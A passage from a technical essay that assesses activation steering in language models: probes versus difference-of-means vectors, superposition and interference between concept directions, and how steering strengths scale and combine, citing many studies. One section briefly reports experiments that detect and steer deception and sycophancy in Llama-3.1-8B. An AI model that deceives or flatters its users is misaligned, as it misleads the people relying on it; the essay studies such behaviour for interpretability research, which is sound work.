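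The evidence from speech recognition is mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce recognition errors for groups of speakers with higher error rates by steering the systems' activations for their speech towards those for groups with fewer errors. In HuBERT, one of the three systems, steering tended to help more at layers where a probe predicted the speaker's age more accurately (a correlation of 0.643). The best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. In Whisper, the same comparison for the speaker's sex gave a correlation of almost zero.

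The clearest example of steering that changed a probe's result but failed the user came from Wav2Vec2, a third speech system. Steering raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.87%, but the shift had vanished by the last layer. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. Speech systems offer only indirect evidence about language models, but checking steering with a probe just after the intervention is an equally easy mistake to make in both.

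### The reply that one should steer with the difference of means

A defender of representation engineering can accept most of the above and reply that probes are for detection and nobody needs to steer with them. The defender would steer with the difference of means instead, as much of the field already does.

Several studies support the reply. Li and colleagues compared several directions for truthfulness in 2023 and found that shifting activations along the difference of means clearly worked better than using a probe's weights. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that Marks and Tegmark later reached the same conclusion with a different test. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments also support it, since steering worked best near the difference of means even where an intermediate direction did somewhat better than the difference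 of means itself.

Bajwa and Poesio checked whether the pattern extends to other behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B they computed directions for deception, for awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and for sycophancy. To measure steering, they shifted a transcript's activations along a direction and then asked the model whether the transcript showed the behaviour. On new kinds of text, logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best, and the difference of means steered best. At the largest strength for high stakes, for example, the difference of means had an effect of 1.34 and ordinary logistic regression had an effect of 0.32, where 1 is the full gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

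For sycophancy, the order reversed. A difference of means detected it best, and a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to attend to steered best. This is probably because the sycophantic and candid responses in each pair differed almost only in their final answer, so averaging over all their tokens to make the steering vectors diluted the difference. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the version of the difference of means that uses only the last token, so this is a weak counterexample to the reply. But it shows that the choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice between a probe and a difference of means.

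In the same experiments, another model graded the steered model's text, and the grades barely moved for deception and for high stakes on new kinds of text. Steering had changed how the model judged a transcript without much changing how it behaved. For sycophancy, the difference of means at a middling strength raised the grade on new maths questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but the model's own judgement moved in the opposite direction and the text became much less coherent. Each grade averaged only 24 replies. The grades matter more for controlling output, and by that measure the advantage of the difference of means is far less clear for deception and high stakes.

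Several of the failures above happened with difference-of-means vectors. These include the inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues and the vectors that had no effect when Billa applied them in early layers. Nwadike and colleagues also found that such vectors failed to improve reasoning. Using the difference of means avoids the error in the worked example, but it does not ensure that later layers use the direction, or use it as intended.

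The reply also requires abandoning the second premise as stated. If the vector that best detects a concept is usually not the best one for steering, then we can't infer from a high AUROC that a vector will control the model. Someone with forty domains would need to run forty steering tests before considering how the vectors affect one another.

The difference of means was perfectly precise in the worked example only because wedding texts and other texts were equally formal on average. If the wedding texts had come from printed invitations and were half a unit more formal, $\Delta\mu$ would be $(1, 0.5)$, and steering with it would make the model more formal as well as more focused on weddings. With the same covariance, the classifier direction would be $(1, -0.5)$, which would make the model less formal by the same amount. Neither formula finds $(1, 0)$, the direction the user wants. Careful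 pairing of texts can remove a difference in formality, but it is much harder to find texts that differ in one domain and not the other when the two overlap in substance, as medicine and law do in a question about a worker's medical file.

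## How many concepts can be kept apart inside a model

The third premise is that steering vectors for different domains stay separate. This could be false because the model has too few dimensions, so that even unrelated concepts interfere with each other. It could also be false because domains such as medicine and law share some of their meaning, which more dimensions wouldn't fix. Simple geometry gives a rough idea of how serious each problem is.

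### Almost-orthogonal directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product, $v_i \cdot v_j$. Suppose for now that the model computes the amount of concept $j$ in an activation $h$ as $v_j \cdot h$, as a probe would. Adding $v_i$ to the activation then changes that amount by $v_i \cdot v_j$. If the directions for weddings and family law have a cosine of 0.3, adding one unit of the weddings direction also increases the amount of family law by 0.3.

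A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, which would be plenty for forty domains if the same activations didn't also have to represent everything else the model has learned, such as French verbs and the rules of cricket.

There is far more room if the directions only have to be nearly orthogonal. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the chance that their cosine is further than $\varepsilon$ from zero is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions contains fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair breaks the limit is below $N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this number is no greater than 1, some set of $N$ directions must respect the limit, and so there is room for at least

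$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 28,000 directions if every cosine has to be within 0.1 of zero, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ if the limit is 0.2.

A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, if it stores them in vectors that are almost orthogonal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as storing features this way, and cites 2022 work on toy models in which superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, a text about weddings seldom also concerns volcanoes, cricket and corporate tax. Few concepts therefore interfere with one another at the same time, and later layers can learn to ignore small amounts of a concept.

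Someone who steers many domains at once makes many concepts present at once, which is the situation that superposition handles badly.

### How much the pushes interfere

The cosine of two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If $n$ random vectors all push at strength 1, each concept receives its own push plus $n-1$ small spillovers, some up and some down. Their total has a typical size of

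$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{d}}$$

This is about 0.16 of one push for 100 vectors and 0.49 for 1,000, but only 0.10 for the forty domains mentioned earlier. If those domains were as unrelated as random directions, lack of room would hardly be an obstacle.

The effect of steering on unrelated concepts depends on how well the later layers filter out small amounts of them. Suppose these layers filter out any amount below 0.2. A single random vector would almost never push an unrelated concept past this threshold, but 100 vectors together would push about 10% of unrelated concepts past it, and 1,000 would push about 34%. The threshold is invented, but any filter tuned to ordinary text would have the same problem.

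Spillover is much worse between related domains, because it mostly points the same way and doesn't cancel. Suppose ten directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with every other, and a user applies all ten at strength 1. Each concept receives its own push and nine spillovers of 0.3, so it moves $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as far as intended. If the user instead raises five of the concepts and lowers the other five, each moves only 0.7 times as far as intended.

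Some of the overlap between vectors may come from how researchers make them. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to generate steering vectors and compares 2,500 of them. When the network received both the steering instruction and the user's prompt, vectors for different concepts resembled one another because the prompts shared templates and sentence structure. The resemblance was much weaker when the network received only the instruction. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between a medical and a legal vector could therefore mean that the two subjects overlap, or that both sets of examples were written as customer questions.

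### A correction for overlap, and its price

If we know the directions, we can remove the spillover between them. For weddings ($v_1$) and family law ($v_2$) with cosine $c$, the corrected wedding vector is

$$w_1 = \frac{v_1 - c\,v_2}{1 - c^2}$$

Its dot product with $v_1$ is 1 and its dot product with $v_2$ is 0, so it moves weddings by one unit and leaves family law still. For $n$ directions, let $G$ be the table of all their cosines, $G_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$. The corrected vectors are

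$$w_i = \sum_{j} (G^{-1})_{ij}\, v_j$$

and each moves its own concept and none of the others on the list. The price is that $w_i$ is longer than $v_i$. When every pair has the same cosine $c$, its length is

$$\|w_i\| = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-2)c}{(1-c)\,(1 + (n-1)c)}}$$

Here are the figures for ten concepts, with uncorrected vectors of length 1:

| Cosine between each pair | Movement of each concept, all ten pushed up | Movement of each concept, five pushed up and five down | Length of a corrected vector |
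|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 3.00 |

The correction adds little to the vector's length when the concept directions have a cosine of 0.3, but at 0.9 the vector has to be three times as long. Text degrades when a push is too large. If the longest usable push has length 1, the corrected vector can move its concept by only a third of a unit. A longer vector also magnifies errors in the estimated directions. If our estimate of one of the other directions is off by 0.1, a vector of length 3 can still move that concept by up to 0.3.

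To push all ten related concepts up by one unit each, it is enough to add the ordinary vectors and divide the strength by 3.7. Pushing related concepts in opposite directions is much harder, but someone with overlapping domains is likely to want exactly that, such as more medical detail and less legal detail in the same answer.

The correction protects only the concepts on the list. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a corrected vector typically has a length of 1.15 if the list has 1,000 concepts and 6.5 if it has 4,000. Beyond 4,096 concepts, no such vector exists, because the listed directions already span the space and no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them. If the model represents more concepts than that, any push that changes one concept will also change at least one other.

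All of this assumes that the model reads each concept with the same direction that we use to push it, which isn't guaranteed. If the later layers read the concepts with the corrected vectors, adding the ordinary wedding vector would leave family law untouched, and our correction would cause the spillover it was meant to remove. At a cosine of 0.3, adding the corrected wedding vector $w_1$ would lower family law by 0.33. We therefore can't tell from the cosine between two steering vectors how much they will interfere unless we also know how the model uses them.

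A practical way around this is to measure what vectors do. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), Chalnev, Siu and Conmy used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a large number of learned features, each present only some of the time. They fitted a linear function

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

that predicts from a steering vector $x$ how much every feature will change. They then used it to construct vectors that should raise one feature and leave the others unchanged. This replaces a guess about how the model reads its activations with observations of its behaviour, though it still assumes that effects are linear in the vector. They also give an example of why such measurements are useful. When they steered Gemma-2-2B with the direction of a single feature, the largest change they list (4.58) was in a very common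 feature with no clear meaning, compared with 1.38 for a feature that stands for the number two.

### What happened in a toy model

Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, tested how crowding affects steering in a small artificial classification task, where they could control how tightly features were packed. They made steering harder by increasing the number of features relative to the number of dimensions, steering more attributes at once, and giving the steered attribute more possible values. They compared steering vectors with more flexible interventions that involve projections.

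Steering vectors performed worse as the task became harder in any of these ways. The flexible interventions performed worse only when they had too little training data. But with little data, steering vectors usually outperformed them, however hard the task was.

A likely reason is that a projection can take account of what the activation already contains. If $v$ has length 1, the intervention

$$h \;\to\; h - (v \cdot h)\,v + t\,v$$

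removes whatever amount of the concept is present and then sets it to $t$. A steering vector that adds one unit takes an activation from 0 to 1, but it also takes another from 1 to 2. With several attributes or several possible values, there are more starting points for which the same addition is wrong.

The study is consistent with the concern about the third premise, but it is weak evidence about language models. Krasheninnikov and Krueger note that their set-up doesn't model features in superposition or features that vary continuously, and they ran no experiments on language models. *ORBIT* (2026) cites an earlier finding that plain addition in real models was "largely unsuccessful" as the number of attributes grew, though interference is only one possible explanation. The result about data is a problem for representation engineering, which is attractive partly because a vector needs so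 few examples. With forty domains, the interventions that still work with so many concepts may need more data than users have for each domain.

### Overlap within a single input

Overlap may cause trouble even when a user steers one concept at a time, because the steering vector also affects concepts the user isn't trying to control. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlap is why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others.

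Their argument begins with one prompt, such as a request to explain tax returns. Let $r$ be the model's activation when it is about to answer normally, and $r_c$ its activation when it is about to give a fluent answer that brings in weddings. The difference $v_d = r_c - r$ is the ideal push for this prompt. Gao and colleagues suppose that it is a sum of contributions from many concepts whose directions may overlap:

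$$v_d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. For example, moving from tax to weddings might also make the answer warmer and less formal. Each term $\alpha_i a_i$ has a part along $v_d$ and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles cancel because the terms add up to $v_d$.

A stored steering vector is an average over many examples, so it won't point exactly along the ideal direction for this prompt. Its component along that direction moves the model towards the fluent wedding answer. Under the hypothesis, the sideways component helps if the target concept dominates it and hinders if other concepts do. Gao and colleagues picture $v_d$ as the axis of a cylinder and the most important sideways directions as a plane across it. Some sectors of that plane help the concept appear, and others delay or suppress it.

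They conclude that, for a given prompt, one can predict the size of the sideways push in advance from $v_d$ and the steering vector, but not its sector. If so, a user could estimate how steering will behave on average but not whether it will work on the next request.

#### What is proved and what is assumed

The cancellation of the sideways parts is algebra, and so is the lemma behind the claim about sectors. The lemma is that if there are more concepts than dimensions, different combinations of concepts can give the same $v_d$. On a flat map, walking one mile east and one mile north leads to the same place as walking 1.41 miles north-east, so someone who sees only where the walker ended up can't tell which route they took.

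The theorem about the size of the sideways push proves less than its wording suggests. Its proof shows only that the portion affecting the concept does not shrink when a steering vector changes in the way that most increases its whole sideways part. But two vectors can have sideways parts of the same size, with one entirely in the plane that affects the concept and the other entirely outside it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the measurable size of the whole sideways part is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the portion that affects the concept.

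The proof about sectors also has a gap. It compares cases where the other concepts' combined sideways pull is weaker or stronger than the target's, but the cancellation derived earlier makes the two pulls equal and opposite, so neither case can occur. The conclusion can still be justified, because $v_d$ alone doesn't determine how much the target concept contributed to it, or even whether the contribution was positive. This limits what can be predicted from $v_d$ and the steering vector, but the full activation or a trial run of the model might still provide the answer.

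The rest consists of modelling assumptions. Gao and colleagues assume that concepts have fixed linear directions and that each point in an idealised space leads to a particular output. They also assume that a two-dimensional plane captures the sideways variation that matters, and that the balance between target and other concepts determines whether steering is helped or hindered. They describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property of models.

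#### The test on 100 concepts

The true concept directions can't be observed, so the experiments test consequences of the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat at two layers each, using 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics. They later repeated the main tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A larger language model classified each output as normal, expressing the concept or nonsense. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 outputs.

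In one experiment they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector for each prompt. Keeping it made the concept appear at lower strengths, but the text stayed coherent longest when it was removed. This suggests that the sideways part isn't just noise. The finding is hard to apply, however, because computing $v_d$ for a prompt requires an example in which the model already expresses the concept.

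Gao and colleagues also tested whether prompts with similar ideal pushes respond similarly to steering. For pairs of prompts, they compared the similarity of the two difference vectors with the gap between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. In Gemma, the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does any theory in which the response depends on something other than $v_d$. Noisy judgements of short outputs would also weaken a real correlation.

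They also mapped the supposed cylinders by optimising 20 vectors of different lengths for each prompt and measuring how well the model could be steered from points around them. Three directions captured about 95% of the variation among the optimised vectors, but much of that agreement may come from the set-up, because every optimisation started from a multiple of the same difference vector. A comparison with random directions is more informative. Moving around the axis changed the average loss by 0.51 for the optimised cylinders and by 0.07 for random ones, so position around the axis had a real effect on average. That effect was much smaller than the effect of moving along the axis, which changed the average loss by 6.05.

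The experiments support the view that overlap between concepts makes the effect of steering depend on the input, which counts against reliable control even with a single vector. They don't establish that the cylinder describes this correctly.

### Orthogonal in a different sense

One reason to be more optimistic is that ordinary angles may be the wrong way to measure overlap. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the version of the linear representation hypothesis that Park, Choe and Veitch published in 2024 includes a "causal inner product". This is a different way of multiplying two vectors, chosen so that concepts which can vary independently come out as orthogonal. In general such a product has the form

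$$\langle x, y \rangle = x^\top M y$$

where the matrix $M$ gives some directions more weight than others. Two steering vectors with an ordinary cosine of 0.3 can be perfectly orthogonal under a suitable $M$. If the later layers respond to activations in the way that $M$ describes, pushing along one vector would leave the other concept alone, and the figure of 3.7 from the earlier example would be a false alarm.

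Gao and colleagues object that no inner product can separate every concept. They imagine a model that has to represent three independent concepts in two dimensions. No choice of $M$ makes all three directions orthogonal, because a two-dimensional space has at most two mutually orthogonal directions under any inner product. The objection is correct about the full set of concepts in a model, but it doesn't rule out an inner product that separates forty chosen domains.

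If none of the forty domain directions is a linear combination of the others, some $M$ will make all of them orthogonal, whether or not the model uses anything like it. The causal inner product is therefore useful for control only if it also separates concepts that were not used to choose it, and if steering then leaves those concepts unchanged. Even then, it can only help with concepts that vary independently, and medicine and law are not fully independent.

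### Neurons that mostly do one job

Research on neurons, the units of the small network (MLP) in each layer, also challenges the idea of crowding. A neuron computes a number from the activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself adds in certain contexts.

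According to the standard view, summarised by Barez and colleagues, single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, partly because of superposition. If so, crowding would affect the model's own representations as well as the vectors that researchers add. But a neuron can respond to several concepts for other reasons. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a model could store its concepts in perfectly orthogonal directions that don't line up with single neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mixture of concepts even though no two concepts interfered with each other.

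Several studies from late 2026 give reason to doubt that neurons mix unrelated concepts as often as people thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as at what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

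Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest, though some mix unrelated roles. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert modules raised its loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of mixed neurons, which came from an early image model. He blames the architecture of its later layers and weak tools for studying them. He found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

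Other researchers disagree. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* measured sparsity in only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and across the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But they needed more neurons for each token, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others. It also reports that different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different degrees, with little overlap between the ranges of activation, so a method that acts only within one range might still separate them.

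Steering usually happens in the residual stream, though, where concepts may overlap even if individual neurons are free of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. The number of neurons makes this plausible. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, all writing to activations with 4,096 coordinates, so the vectors they add cannot all be orthogonal, even if each neuron represents only one concept.

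Experiments also show the difference between neurons and the activations they write to. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of it. When they instead used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream, they initially needed about 100 times as many units. This doesn't demonstrate superposition, since orthogonal concepts that don't line up with the coordinates could give the same result. But it does make even good evidence about neurons a weak guide to how well vectors stay apart in the activations people add them to.

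Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons directly works about as well as trained methods. It would reduce accidental mixing, but the studies that find clean neurons count a neuron as mixed only if it combines *unrelated* concepts. A neuron that promoted the word "confidential" in texts about either doctors or lawyers would count as clean. Strengthening it to make medical answers more discreet would change legal answers too.

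## Whether pushes scale and add up

How much a user has to test depends on the fourth premise, that pushes along steering vectors scale and add like ordinary numbers. If effects add, a user who has measured how each of forty vectors affects every domain can calculate what any combination will do. If vectors can interact in pairs, the user also has to test 780 pairs. If any combination can have an effect of its own, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations ($2^{40}$) to test, even when each vector is either off or on at a single strength.

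### Small pushes and large ones

Let $F(h)$ be a score for how strongly the output will show some property, given the activation $h$. If $F$ is smooth, the effect of adding two small vectors $a$ and $b$ is approximately

$$F(h+a+b) - F(h) \approx E(a) + E(b) + a^\top H b$$

where $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ are the effects of each vector alone and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. The last term is the interaction, which grows with the product of the two strengths. Suppose that at strength 1 each vector has an effect of 1 and the interaction is 0.05. Ignoring any other curvature, at strength 4 each effect is 4 and the interaction is 0.8. At strength 20 the interaction is as large as either effect.

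So pushes scale and add up in any smooth network if they are small enough. The premise requires that they also do so at strengths that visibly change what the model writes.

Even if everything up to the last layer were perfectly linear, the probabilities of words would not be. The model gives each token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. If steering at strength $\alpha$ raises the score of token $z$ by $\alpha c_z$, the token's probability changes at the rate

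$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,(c_z - \bar{c})$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains only while steering favours it more than the average. As the strength rises, the most favoured tokens take over and pull the average up, so a token that gained at first can lose later.

Here is an invented case in which the wedding vector favours "wedding" ($c = 2$) and, even more, the rarer word "bride" ($c = 3$):

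| Steering strength | Probability of "wedding" | Probability of "bride" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.00001 |

Raising the strength from 1 to 2 more than doubles the probability of "wedding", but raising it from 2 to 3 barely changes it, and beyond 3 the probability falls. At strength 6 the model would write "bride" nearly every time. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun and Eickhoff (2026) found similar degradation in real models when they steered the properties of summaries. High strengths consistently led to repetition, and also to invented facts. The best trade-off between control and quality came from combining moderate steering with a prompt.

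### How strength works in practice

According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Bigelow and colleagues showed in 2025 that when a concept's geometry fits the linear representation hypothesis, a linear increase in the concept's log-probability accurately describes the effect of steering. The effect is less clear for concepts with a different geometry.

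Even when a push's effect grows linearly with its strength, the rate of growth is still unknown. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions using a built-in direction for each concept, so the directions don't have to be estimated afterwards. Even in this model, the same strength changes the output scores more for some concepts than for others. The designers therefore adjust the strength for each concept until its largest effect on any token reaches a fixed target.

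The strength an ordinary steering vector needs can differ greatly between models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the strengths that one probe-based method needed in Llama-3.2-3B were less than a twentieth of those it needed in two other models. The useful strength can also depend on the direction of the push. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots searched for the best strengths in Llama 2 7B Chat. At layer 10, the best strength was 10 for making the model more myopic and 1 for making it less so. For sycophancy, it was 1 for adding and 20 for subtracting. Part of this is noise, since sycophancy hardly responded to steering, but the results fit poorly with the idea that steering works equally well in both directions.

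Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, try choosing the strength separately for each prompt. They sample several strengths from a bell curve, whose centre and width depend on how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector, and compare the results. This improved their measure of steering on a little over 77% of prompts. The other 23% or so is a large share for anyone who needs a vector to work on nearly every input.

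A study of risk-taking shows that pushing harder also doesn't broaden a vector's effects. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors in nine ways and added them to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the models' self-reports on two questionnaires and their behavior in two games where a player can collect more reward by risking a loss. One game involves turning over cards, and the other involves pumping up a balloon. As a baseline, they steered with random vectors of matching strength.

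Vectors made from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but changed their behaviour in none of 40. Kocielnik and colleagues then varied the strength from 0.5 to 8, and the average effect of these vectors on behaviour stayed within the range they expected from random vectors. Vectors made from the models' own choices in a game had a large effect on behaviour and very little on self-report, and their effect on behaviour grew at higher strengths.

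This partly supports the premise, because a stronger push increased the effect the vector already had. But that effect didn't always match the concept the vector was named after. The vectors made from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so turning up a "risk-taking" vector made from the card game mostly increases card-turning.

### One direction that steers for four tasks

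*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) showed that changing the strength of a push can produce an entirely different effect, not just more or less of the intended one.

In the first experiment, Hewitt learned one direction $v$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Steering with each $\alpha_i v$ makes the model perform a different one of four tasks and none of the other three. One task is to respond with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model, to prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

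In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. This is like adding a wedding vector to a politeness vector, each of which had passed its own tests, and getting text about volcanoes.

Most earlier counterexamples to linearity came from small networks trained on artificial tasks or involved concepts with an obvious shape, such as the days of the week, which form a ring. Hewitt instead used common language models and common steering goals.

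Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, using what researchers call a KL-regularised likelihood objective. For prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, such an objective has the general form

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum \log p_v(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(p_v, p_0)$$

where $p_v$ and $p_0$ are the model's probabilities with and without steering. The first term rewards a vector for making the desired answers likely. The second penalises it for changing the model's predictions, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

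It may seem strange that one direction could do four jobs, but a few neurons are enough to make it possible. Let $x$ be the amount of the push, and suppose that each neuron outputs zero until $x$ passes some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Writing $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero, three such neurons can compute

$$[x-1]_+ - 2\,[x-2]_+ + [x-3]_+$$

This is 0 up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$, and returns to 0 from $x = 3$ onwards. If later layers turn a positive result into talk about weddings, the model talks about them at strength 2 but not at strength 3 or above. Three more neurons with higher thresholds could make it talk about volcanoes at strength 5. Thresholds can also stop the effects of two pushes from adding up. A neuron that computes $[x_1 + x_2 - 1.5]_+$ outputs 0 when either push is applied alone at strength 1, but 0.5 when both are applied at that strength.

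A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons with some kind of threshold, and a vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates that gradient descent can adjust to meet only four requirements. This freedom makes it less surprising that vectors meeting all four exist, as Hewitt's experiments showed.

### Whether such vectors are too artificial to matter

One objection is that nobody would steer with these vectors, because Hewitt found them by searching for vectors that break the rules. A similar search can find a pattern of specks that makes an image classifier label a bus as an ostrich. A difference-of-means vector comes from averages over real text, so it may follow the rules better.

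Hewitt anticipates this argument and sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than a vector found by gradient descent. The average of many points in a space with thousands of dimensions may not resemble any activation the model computes. Hewitt also cites several studies in which vectors found by gradient descent steer better than averages and preserve more of the text's quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

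One candidate is easy to state. At strength 1, a difference of means moves the average activation of texts without the concept exactly onto the average of texts with it:

$$\mu^- + (\mu^+ - \mu^-) = \mu^+$$

So it moves activations, on average, to a place where the model has been before. That gives some protection at strength 1 but none at strength 4. For a sum of two vectors, it works only if the averages of four kinds of text form a parallelogram:

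$$\mu_{\text{polite wedding}} - \mu_{\text{polite}} = \mu_{\text{wedding}} - \mu_{\text{neither}}$$

A user could check this for any two domains without steering the model, given enough texts of each kind. Even a perfect result would apply only to averages, and individual activations could still fall outside the range the model normally produces.

Ordinary steering vectors also may not represent the concepts they are named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took vectors made by four methods for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and broke them down into sparse autoencoder features. If a vector encoded its concept, the matching feature should have been among its largest components. That feature appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. This could be because the autoencoders lack a good feature for many of the concepts, but the result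 still makes it hard to assume that a vector named "weddings" consists of the model's own representation of weddings.

A better version of the objection doesn't depend on naturalness. Hewitt's vectors do four tasks because they were optimised to do four tasks. Vectors optimised for one task at one strength have no such objective, and there is no evidence yet on how often they switch to a different task by accident. However, training a vector at one strength doesn't optimise it to behave sensibly at other strengths, and training two vectors separately doesn't optimise their sum.

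Hewitt's argument also conflates how a model represents features with how it responds to vectors added from outside. The experiments are aimed at two tenets that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024: a model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's direction, and represents greater intensity by adding more of it. These tenets describe what the model does when it reads and writes ordinary text, but Hewitt tested the response to added vectors. A model could represent polite wedding speeches as a sum of directions for politeness and weddings and still respond bizarrely to sums it had never encountered. Control depends on that response, so Hewitt's conclusion about control holds whether or not Olah's tenets are correct.

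The two experiments show that directions of this kind exist in ordinary models. The fourth premise therefore does not hold for all steering vectors, and it is unsafe to test a vector at one strength and use it at another. The experiments do not show that difference-of-means vectors usually fail in this way, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. Determining how ordinary vectors combine requires trials that combine them.

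### Adding ordinary vectors together

Van der Weij and colleagues ran the first serious trial, which is now mainly of historical interest. They made difference-of-means vectors for five behaviours: myopia, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They then gave the model two-choice questions and counted how often it chose the answer that matched the behaviour. When applied one at a time, every vector except the one for sycophancy could both increase and decrease its behaviour.

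They then merged all five vectors into one and applied it at a single layer. They tried eight versions, using either the sum or the mean, with or without weighting each vector by its best individual strength, and either adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally made the model choose answers opposing immigration less often, and subtracting it made the model choose them more often. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

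Injecting each vector at its own layer, from layer 11 for myopia to layer 15 for immigration, worked better. Of the four behaviours that could be steered individually, myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as strongly as they had alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically, and agreeableness moved the wrong way at low strengths. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at a strength of 1 in either direction.

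It isn't obvious why separate layers should help. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream, so by layer 15 the activation contains all five vectors anyway. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that spreading the vectors out disturbs each behaviour's pattern less. But they tried 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors and only eight versions of the merged one, which gave the separate vectors more chances to succeed. They also used a single number to set the strength of all five vectors, so they never tested raising one behaviour while lowering another, which is the case that matters most for overlapping domains.

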